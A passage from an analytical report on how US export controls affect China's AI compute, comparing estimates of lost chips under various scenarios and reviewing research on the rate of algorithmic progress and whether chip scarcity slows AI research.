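*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on capital in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If both groups could buy the same chips at the same prices, you might expect a similar ratio in new compute. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at 16 to 1, which suggests that the controls have halved the compute Chinese companies get for their money. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts the advantage in total compute at only six or seven to one in 2027, which the difference in spending would explain without any effect from the controls.

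This comparison is too crude to support a firm conclusion. Capital spending includes buildings and leaves out rent paid for chips abroad, and budgets depend on the controls, since a company with more chips can sell more services. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by 60%, a figure that avoids some of these problems. If that held for China's whole stock of chips, then without sanctions China would have about 7.4 million H100-equivalents for the same money instead of 4.6 million, a loss of 2.8 million.

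Money limits some developers far more than others. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. A start-up with small revenues could not have bought a huge cluster even without export restrictions, while ByteDance probably could have.

### What Beijing would have allowed

The Chinese government has also blocked American chips. In 2025 its regulators banned purchases of two of Nvidia's reduced chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Institute for Progress. After the US allowed sales of the H200, China effectively blocked imports of it so that Chinese companies would buy domestic chips. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) reported in August that H200 shipments into China remained highly uncertain.

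The block is incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and reports that the authorities often ignore grey-market imports. The Economist adds that many H200s are said to be stored in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them in gradually.

How to count Beijing's block on Nvidia chips depends on the baseline. If Washington lifted its limits on the H200 tomorrow, Beijing would still keep most of the chips out, so by that baseline the American limits remove very little compute. If the baseline is a world in which the controls never existed, the estimate depends on whether Beijing would have blocked Nvidia anyway. Chinese leaders might have done so to build up their own industry. But the controls also made dependence on American chips look dangerous,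 and to the extent that this led Beijing to impose the block, the chips it turned away are an indirect effect of US policy. An analyst should report the loss both with and without those chips.

Beijing's import block does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, so American rules are often the tightest limit on that compute. A rule on renting can therefore remove a lot of compute even when a ban on sales removes little.

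### Would China have made more chips or fewer?

The controls on chipmaking equipment reduce China's own output, and the controls on finished chips encourage it. A counterfactual estimate has to undo both.

Chris Miller argues that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would be further ahead if it could buy the equipment the controls bar. The Council on Foreign Relations also blames the equipment controls for holding SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for making the most advanced chips, and the US and Dutch governments have kept those machines from China since 2019.

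Memory currently seems to be the more serious shortage. CXMT, the main Chinese maker, has begun producing HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022. According to the Economist, only a fifth of its output is usable. 80,000 Hours says just 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. It thinks 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's processor dies. But the Economist describes SMIC's capacity as limited too, and SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC.

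SMIC itself reports a much larger figure, 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Most of those wafers carry older kinds of chips. Adjusted for their larger size, SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers are only about 12% of that total.

Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the target is roughly 375,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 B300-equivalents. That is near the top of IFP's range for Huawei's output, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. By IFP's estimates, Huawei makes only 1 to 2% as much AI compute as the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia alone.

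Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has long argued that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. "All in all, the export controls were a failure," he told reporters in 2025, according to China Digital Times' *As Export Controls Fuel Domestic Innovation, China’s AI Industry Closes Gap*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the market has moved in the direction he describes. Huawei's share of China's AI processor sales doubled in two years to about a fifth in 2025, and Huawei expects revenue from these chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and it has been training V5 on them, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

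Market share can mislead here, because Chinese companies' share can rise while the total supply of chips falls. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. TrendForce also expects their shipments to grow by about 83%. If last year's market was 100 chips, 45 of them Chinese, this year's would include about 82 Chinese chips. If those are 90% of the market, the total is about 91. The market would shrink slightly because Nvidia officially shipped nothing new in the first half of the year.

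The main argument against Huang's view, made by the Institute for Progress, is that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at full production, so American chips would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's. This is convincing for 2026, when a memory shortage limits output regardless of demand. It is weaker for 2030, because orders and subsidies lead to new factories after several years, and a guaranteed home market makes those factories easier to finance. SMIC plans to raise its output at 7 and 5 nanometres to half a million wafers a month by then. Beijing's import blocks also bring Huawei customers, so American policy does not explain all of Huawei's growth.

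### The rule on rented compute

ChinaTalk estimated the effect of the November 2026 rule in months of compute delay. Its model counts installed compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including what is rented abroad.

The most important input is the rule's effective reach, the share of China's rented compute that it actually stops. This depends on how much renting the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much gets through anyway:

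reach = scope × (1 − approvals) × (1 − leakage)

The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of reach. For example, if the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest leaks (all invented values), the reach is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 57%, and the delay is a little over six months. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months corresponds to a reach of just over half.

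Other assumptions give very different answers. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule's text covers nearly all the rented frontier compute that analysts can see, but scope might fall to 50% if BIS reads the exemption for recommender systems generously. With 50% scope, half the applications approved and 40% leakage, the reach is 15% and the delay is less than two months. With 95% scope, 5% of applications approved and 10% leakage, the delay would be about nine months. Uncertainty about reach accounts for roughly half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

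There is some reason to expect leakage, which would reduce the effect. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Industry insiders say Chinese companies are looking at data centres in the United States and Europe, through local firms with no obvious ties to China. But the full effect could also be larger, because the model leaves out the rule's foundry provisions, and TSMC and Samsung have already begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

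IFP's forecasts provide a rough check on the estimate of one month per ten points. IFP expects China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and rentals to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. A rule that stopped every rental, with nothing to replace them, would leave China with 6 million at the end of 2027. Without the rule, and assuming a steady growth rate, China would have passed 6 million about seven months earlier, which comes to 0.7 months per ten points. ChinaTalk's figure should be higher because it is for a year later and counts only large clusters, where rentals matter more.

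The national figure also doesn't show which developers lose chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of chips, which smaller developers lack. If the big companies do not share them, Moonshot could lose most of its training compute even if the national loss is modest.

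### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group considers a wider set of policies and estimates the ratio of installed compute in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces the rule on renting, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

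| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium says strict enforcement doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. If the ratio would otherwise be 6 that year, China loses half its compute. Half of the 8.8 million that IFP forecasts is 4.4 million. Ending all rentals would remove 2.8 million of that, and the other 1.6 million would have to come from keeping out H200s and smuggled chips. This is possible, but it requires nearly perfect enforcement within a year.

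Halving the stock sets China back one doubling time, which is about a year on IFP's forecast. That is twice ChinaTalk's six months, which is unsurprising because Rhodium models closing three channels almost completely, while ChinaTalk models closing one about halfway. IFP estimates a still larger ratio, 31 to 1, for 2026 if there are no American exports or smuggling. That ratio appears to compare the compute each country would gain that year, whereas Rhodium also counts chips already in place.

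By 2030, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in the strict scenario ranges from 5:1 to 17:1. The range is wide because most of China's remaining compute comes from domestic chips, and estimates of how fast their production will grow differ. But the ratios exaggerate the disagreement. If American compute is 100 in every case, strict restrictions reduce China's compute from 20 to about 6 with slow growth in domestic production, and from 33 to 20 with fast growth. China loses 13 or 14 units in both cases, but that is 70% of its compute with slow growth and 40% with fast growth.

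Fast growth in domestic production would also give China another 13 or 14 units, about as much as American leniency would. If Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast, the choice is between lenient controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and both lead to a ratio of 5 to 1. The controls would then remove no compute in 2030, although they would have removed a great deal in the years before. If production depends mainly on machines and memory that China cannot buy, strict controls lead to a ratio closer to 17 to 1. Epoch AI leans towards the second view. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and it does not think China will expand memory production enough to catch up by then.

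## Measuring algorithmic progress against compute scaling

How long a loss of chips matters depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. A developer that loses half its chips can regain a given capability once the compute required for it halves, so the setback is much shorter if that takes two months than if it takes two years.

Nobody can observe the rate of algorithmic progress directly, because developers improved their algorithms, their data and their supply of chips at the same time, and a better model reflects all three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates of how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. Their margins of error together range from 1.1 to 300 times less.

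### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set the size of the errors that come from a finite model and finite data, and α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

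This law has no date in it, so a model of a given size would do as well in 2014 as in 2023. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective values that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the date of the model in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. If α′ is 0.35, a model published two years after the reference date performs like one of twice its size, since e^0.7 is about 2. Putting the effective values into the first equation gives

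L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−αα′(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−ββ′(Y − Y₀))

Both error terms now shrink over time even if nobody builds a larger model or collects more text.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′ and doubles in

T = ln 2 / (α′ + β′)

T is also the time in which the compute required for a given result halves.

Ho and colleagues fitted the law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Their central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. They also tried about 90 variants of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months.

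To turn a halving time of T months into a yearly factor, count the halvings in a year and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12/T) = 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

At the central estimate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 370 in a year and 140 in two years. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI has since recalculated it with newer data and gets 1.5 to 64.

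These results end in 2023 and leave out what developers do to a model after its initial training on text, including the training in step-by-step reasoning behind many recent gains. In the period they cover, compute contributed more than algorithms. From 2014 to 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold, while better methods had the same effect, by extrapolation, as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Ho and colleagues also split the credit using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be added. By that measure, compute accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement. Between an early transformer from 2018 (the design behind nearly all current language models) and GPT-3, the larger model and additional data account for about 93%.

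No pair of models in the data shows a gain as large as 22,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one.

### Newer estimates are higher

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, so newer studies use test scores instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests. They then relate capability to training compute F:

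capability = k · ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with a given proportional increase in compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Across the three generations, that factor ranges from 1 to 50.

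The same numbers can be used to estimate how fast progress would continue without any growth in compute. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that came from algorithms and data. A developer that added no chips would therefore improve at a little over half the frontier's pace, if it received the average gain from algorithms and data. That gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the developer's pace could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the frontier's.

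*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate and uses a more direct method. Aaron Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and finds the first model that reached it. He then lists each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median across scores, and 57-fold by a weighted average. At those rates, it would halve every two or three months.

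The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies algorithmic progress of roughly 40-fold a year. But it also writes much longer answers, which Scher notes makes it more expensive to run. A country short of chips would therefore need part of the compute it saved in training to serve users.

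Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. The trend lines for different scores imply that the compute needed falls anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Because he selects the model that used the least compute at each score, a model whose compute has been underestimated can set the trend. A commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still found a median reduction of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The commenter did agree that an estimate of 3-fold a year is too low. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

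Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix to the 2025 paper. Their median estimate was 10× per year, with a range from 2× to 400×, and they considered the method less reliable than their main approach. Scher replies that their main estimate depends on only 12 Llama models, while the direct method uses more models. Both criticisms seem fair.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

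Scher says he measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is how much faster the best models improve because of better algorithms. You can measure catch-up progress from release dates, test scores and compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because you have to know how well the old methods would have done with today's compute, and hardly anyone trains an outdated design on that scale.

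There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress. A follower knows that the capability is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reach the leader's level but does not take anyone past it, so it raises the catch-up rate and contributes little to the frontier rate. Scher includes distilled models, while Ho and colleagues exclude those they can identify. On the other hand, if returns to compute diminish sharply at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth more there, because achieving the same gains without them would take an enormous increase in chips.

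A high catch-up rate is a reason to expect Chinese developers to reach today's American capabilities despite the controls. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of capping the leading developers' compute, because they have nobody to copy. The rate would fall if leading developers kept their best models to themselves.

The efficiency of training and the efficiency of running a model can also improve at different rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that look similar: a halving of compute requirements every eight months, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of four times a year, and three times a year from a study of prices. But the price study measures the cost of using models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That kind of efficiency determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and it can improve while training costs stay the same.

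Epoch AI's review of all these estimates ends with a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who also worked on both studies by Ho and colleagues, adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Why history cannot settle the rate

Estimates differ so much mainly because compute and algorithms rose together. You can see the problem with the capability equation above. Suppose that the compute in leading training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its historical rate, while capability rises by 0.55 units. Then

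0.55 = k · ln 4.5 + Δb

This is one equation with two unknowns. If k is large, most of the improvement came from compute, and if k is small, most of it came from algorithms. Solving for the yearly factor from algorithms gives e^(0.55/k)/4.5, and the three Llama generations produce very different answers:

| Source of k | k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Part due to algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
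| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 times | 3.5 times |
| Llama | 0.18 | 21 times | 4.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 times | 22 times |

All three rows fit the same history and are close to the factors of 4, 5 and 20 that Ho and colleagues get from the full data. They trust the Llama 3.1 figure least, but they could not explain why it is so different and had no strong reason to drop it.

When better algorithms and more compute always arrive together, an analyst can't tell from models' performance how much each contributed. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Adding more models that follow the same pattern hardly helps. The analyst needs exceptions, such as an old design trained with a lot of compute or a new one trained with very little.

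Data quality makes algorithmic progress even harder to measure. In the 2024 scaling law, effective data rises in the same way whether an algorithm learns more from each token or the developer has found better text. Ho and colleagues say their model cannot separate the two effects, so what people call algorithmic progress usually includes gains from better data.

Laboratories also differ in skill. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the time-horizon forecast discussed earlier, has pointed out that the 2024 study assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the study's fit does not correctly separate the effects of compute and algorithms. According to Epoch AI, algorithmic efficiency might be growing as much as nine times more slowly than estimated, at about 1.13 times a year instead of three. Better algorithms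 would then take many years to make up for a chip shortage.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why a different target would have given a different rate. If the target is easy, old designs can reach it with a little more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. Old designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

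### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments can separate the effects of causes that occurred together historically. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss.

They began with ablations, which means replacing one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, and swapped in older components one at a time:

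- A newer activation function, the simple calculation between a network's layers, saves 1.17-fold.
- Rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order, saves 1.44-fold compared with the original method.
- Rescaling the network's internal values before each processing step instead of after it saves 1.87-fold.
- The Adam optimiser, a procedure for adjusting the weights, also saves 1.87-fold compared with its older rival.
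- Newer schedules for how fast the model learns save less than 5%.

The combined saving is smaller than the product of the separate savings. With four of the older components put back together, the transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate gains gives 3.43 times. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse among new ones than it did in its original setting, so testing components one by one would exaggerate each new component's value.

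All the changes tested, including the switch to transformers from the LSTM, the leading earlier design for language models, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying this by estimates from other studies for better datasets (3-fold), mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold), and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of about 76-fold. The 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

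To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, C is training compute, and a determines how fast the remaining loss falls as compute grows. The exponent a is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the increase therefore came from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, and updating the transformer's components added little.

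A small difference in exponents has a large effect at scale. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs than a transformer:

C_LSTM / C_transformer ∝ C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_transformer^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, so an advantage of around 6-fold at 10^15 operations grows to thousands-fold by 10^22.

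Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of 3,360-fold at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute level they assign to 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold. Better guidance on dividing compute between model size and data, which also matters more at scale, contributes 3.7-fold. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute only 2.6-fold. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the gain depends on scale. The total gain comes to 2.1 times a year at the frontier, but a developer that stayed at 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.3 to 1.4 times a year.

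These numbers depend on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction varies the total between 485-fold and almost 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the measured losses. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. The study covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning training. It is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but the exact share that does is much less certain.

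### What a developer with few chips receives

Suppose a leading developer increases its compute tenfold while the compute of a follower under chip restrictions stays the same. Both use the same transformer design, and neither invents anything new. Measured against an LSTM, the leader's algorithms have become 2.4 times more efficient, while the follower's have not improved. The field's average rate of algorithmic progress therefore includes some gains that developers got by buying more chips, and a developer that cannot buy more chips will not get those gains.

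This should not be counted as a disadvantage on top of the missing chips. To match the leader, the follower still needs ten times its present compute, not 24 times, because it already has the same design. The error is to assume that the follower's fixed stock of chips will do three times as much next year because efficiency triples each year on average. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. As mixture-of-experts transformers grow, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a factor of two.

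Scale-dependent gains may also be hard to spot in small trials, which is one way a shortage of compute could affect research itself.

Better data probably helps small developers more than better model designs do. If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a million-fold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain that, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. In training runs of at most 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

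The two gains overlap, so the joint improvement is smaller than their product. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. They expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from a great deal of mediocre text. Anyone with a modest cluster can therefore make this kind of progress, and may even benefit more from it than developers with larger clusters. Their study leaves out text written by experts or generated by other models. Leading American companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a poorer developer may lack the money for it as well as the chips.

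Comparisons of larger models at fixed compute also provide some evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from that comparison. Some of that gain may come from training on a stronger model's outputs.

For a Chinese developer whose compute keeps growing almost as fast as the frontier's, a reasonable starting assumption is that algorithmic progress averages 3 to 10 times a year. If the developer's compute has stopped growing, the small experiments suggest a rate of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year from public methods and data, and the gpt-oss comparison suggests somewhat more. The rate could be higher still if the developer can learn from a stronger model. An estimate of the controls' effect should therefore use a lower rate for the restricted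 path than for the unrestricted one, or at least show how the estimate changes if the rates differ.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally from algorithmic progress. Even a high rate of progress therefore brings the follower closer to the leader only if the leader's methods improve more slowly.

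## Whether scarce compute slows or speeds algorithmic research

A chip shortage may also change how fast a developer improves its own methods. In simple estimates, the follower has fewer chips but its algorithmic progress is unchanged. Such estimates understate the effect of the controls if researchers need chips to find better methods, and overstate it if a shortage makes researchers more inventive.

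### The claim that scarcity forces efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. Companies that can buy all the chips they want have little reason to use them carefully. DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add chips, so they looked for ways to train with less compute.

Two of DeepSeek's methods illustrate how better algorithms can reduce the need for memory and compute. While a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token and has to fetch that data for each new one. Multi-head latent attention compresses the stored data, so the chip needs less memory and spends less time loading it. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Older methods often trained a second network to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek's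 method doesn't need that network, because it has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compare the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 31 million Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, which they rate as no better. The elevenfold difference reflects every difference between the two companies, including their data, so it can't be attributed to particular methods.

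Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, describe how the Chinese company Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which have only about 15% of the H100's processing speed. Tencent chose a mixture-of-experts design and relied on several other techniques:

- The bfloat16 number format takes half the memory of ordinary 32-bit numbers but covers the same range. Mixed-precision training, which uses such formats, can be up to 2.5 times faster on an A100.
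- Sharding splits a model that is too large for one chip across many. The H20's large memory helps here.
- Direct links let chips read each other's memory without going through the computer's main processor.

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that weaker chips can train a competitive model. But we can learn little from it about whether scarcity produces new methods, because Tencent mostly applied tools that anyone could download. Google introduced the bfloat16 number format and Microsoft wrote the software that Tencent used for sharding, and neither company was short of chips by Chinese standards.

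DeepSeek's own inventions are more relevant, but they only show what its engineers did under the controls. Brookings doesn't compare this with what the same engineers would have done with more chips. They might have found the same methods and used them to train a larger model.

Epoch AI gives a better reason to expect some benefit from scarcity. A risky idea that fails wastes much more compute in a much larger training run, so developers with many chips may keep to proven methods while those with few try riskier ideas that could save a lot of compute. To cancel out the controls, though, a developer that lost half its chips would need algorithms twice as efficient as it would otherwise have had. If it published them, as DeepSeek did, the leaders would benefit too.

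### What developers spend on experiments

The opposite claim is that researchers need a lot of compute to find new methods and check that they work at scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total spending on research and development compute with the cost of training the models they released. The spending figures for the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), come from stock market filings.

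| Developer | Research and development compute, about one year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without that family of models, MiniMax's share would be around 12%. The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

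Still, all three developers chose to spend most of their research budgets on something other than the final training run, including MiniMax and Z.ai, which had very little compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two Chinese developers combined. If experiments were optional, you would expect the developers with the least compute to skip them.

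These figures don't measure how much research a developer loses when it has fewer chips. A laboratory that has to halve its experiments will drop the least promising ones first, so it should lose less than half of its discoveries. A shortage seriously slows research only if the dropped experiments would have found something useful and neither careful thought nor other people's results can replace them.

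Epoch AI adds that developers with plenty of compute produced many of the most important innovations, including modern transformer-based models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But these companies also pay the most for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so compute may not be the reason for their innovations.

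### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to develop individual innovations. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total number of operations in the paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

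Many of the experiments used little compute. Those in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any operations, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check the result. Some of these still required many chips at once. The sharding method that Tencent used took a negligible number of operations, but its inventors tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

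Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half used no more computing speed than eight H100s provide, and about half used no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for this kind of work.

The count does not support so strong a conclusion. Barnett could include only published successes. He acknowledges that his figures leave out failed attempts, and often the larger runs that later confirmed a method. They also leave out secret methods and everything developers do after initial training. A cap also differs from a chip shortage, because a cap limits the size of each experiment, while a shortage mainly limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. China has enough chips for any experiment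 on Barnett's list, but a laboratory with half as many chips can try only half as many ideas at once.

The number of chips will matter more if experiments keep using more compute. Among innovations that took significant compute to develop, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or roughly a month on the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A laboratory with 50,000 H100s could run 50 such experiments at a time, and one with 5,000 could run five. Part of the growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips to use, and Barnett expects them to economise if chips become scarce.

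### Methods that look bad in small tests

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer, because some methods help mainly in large models. Sanderson and colleagues call these methods compute-dependent, and they call methods that help about equally at any scale compute-independent. They measure each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse.

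From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and they class both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, and rotary position encoding each give a gain of about 1.7 at any scale. If these estimates are right, the half of Barnett's innovations that fit under a tight cap could account for much less than half of the progress. But discovering a method that helps large models doesn't always take large experiments, since the inventors of the transformer did their work on eight chips.

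Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes and measured the gain from each method:

| Method | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
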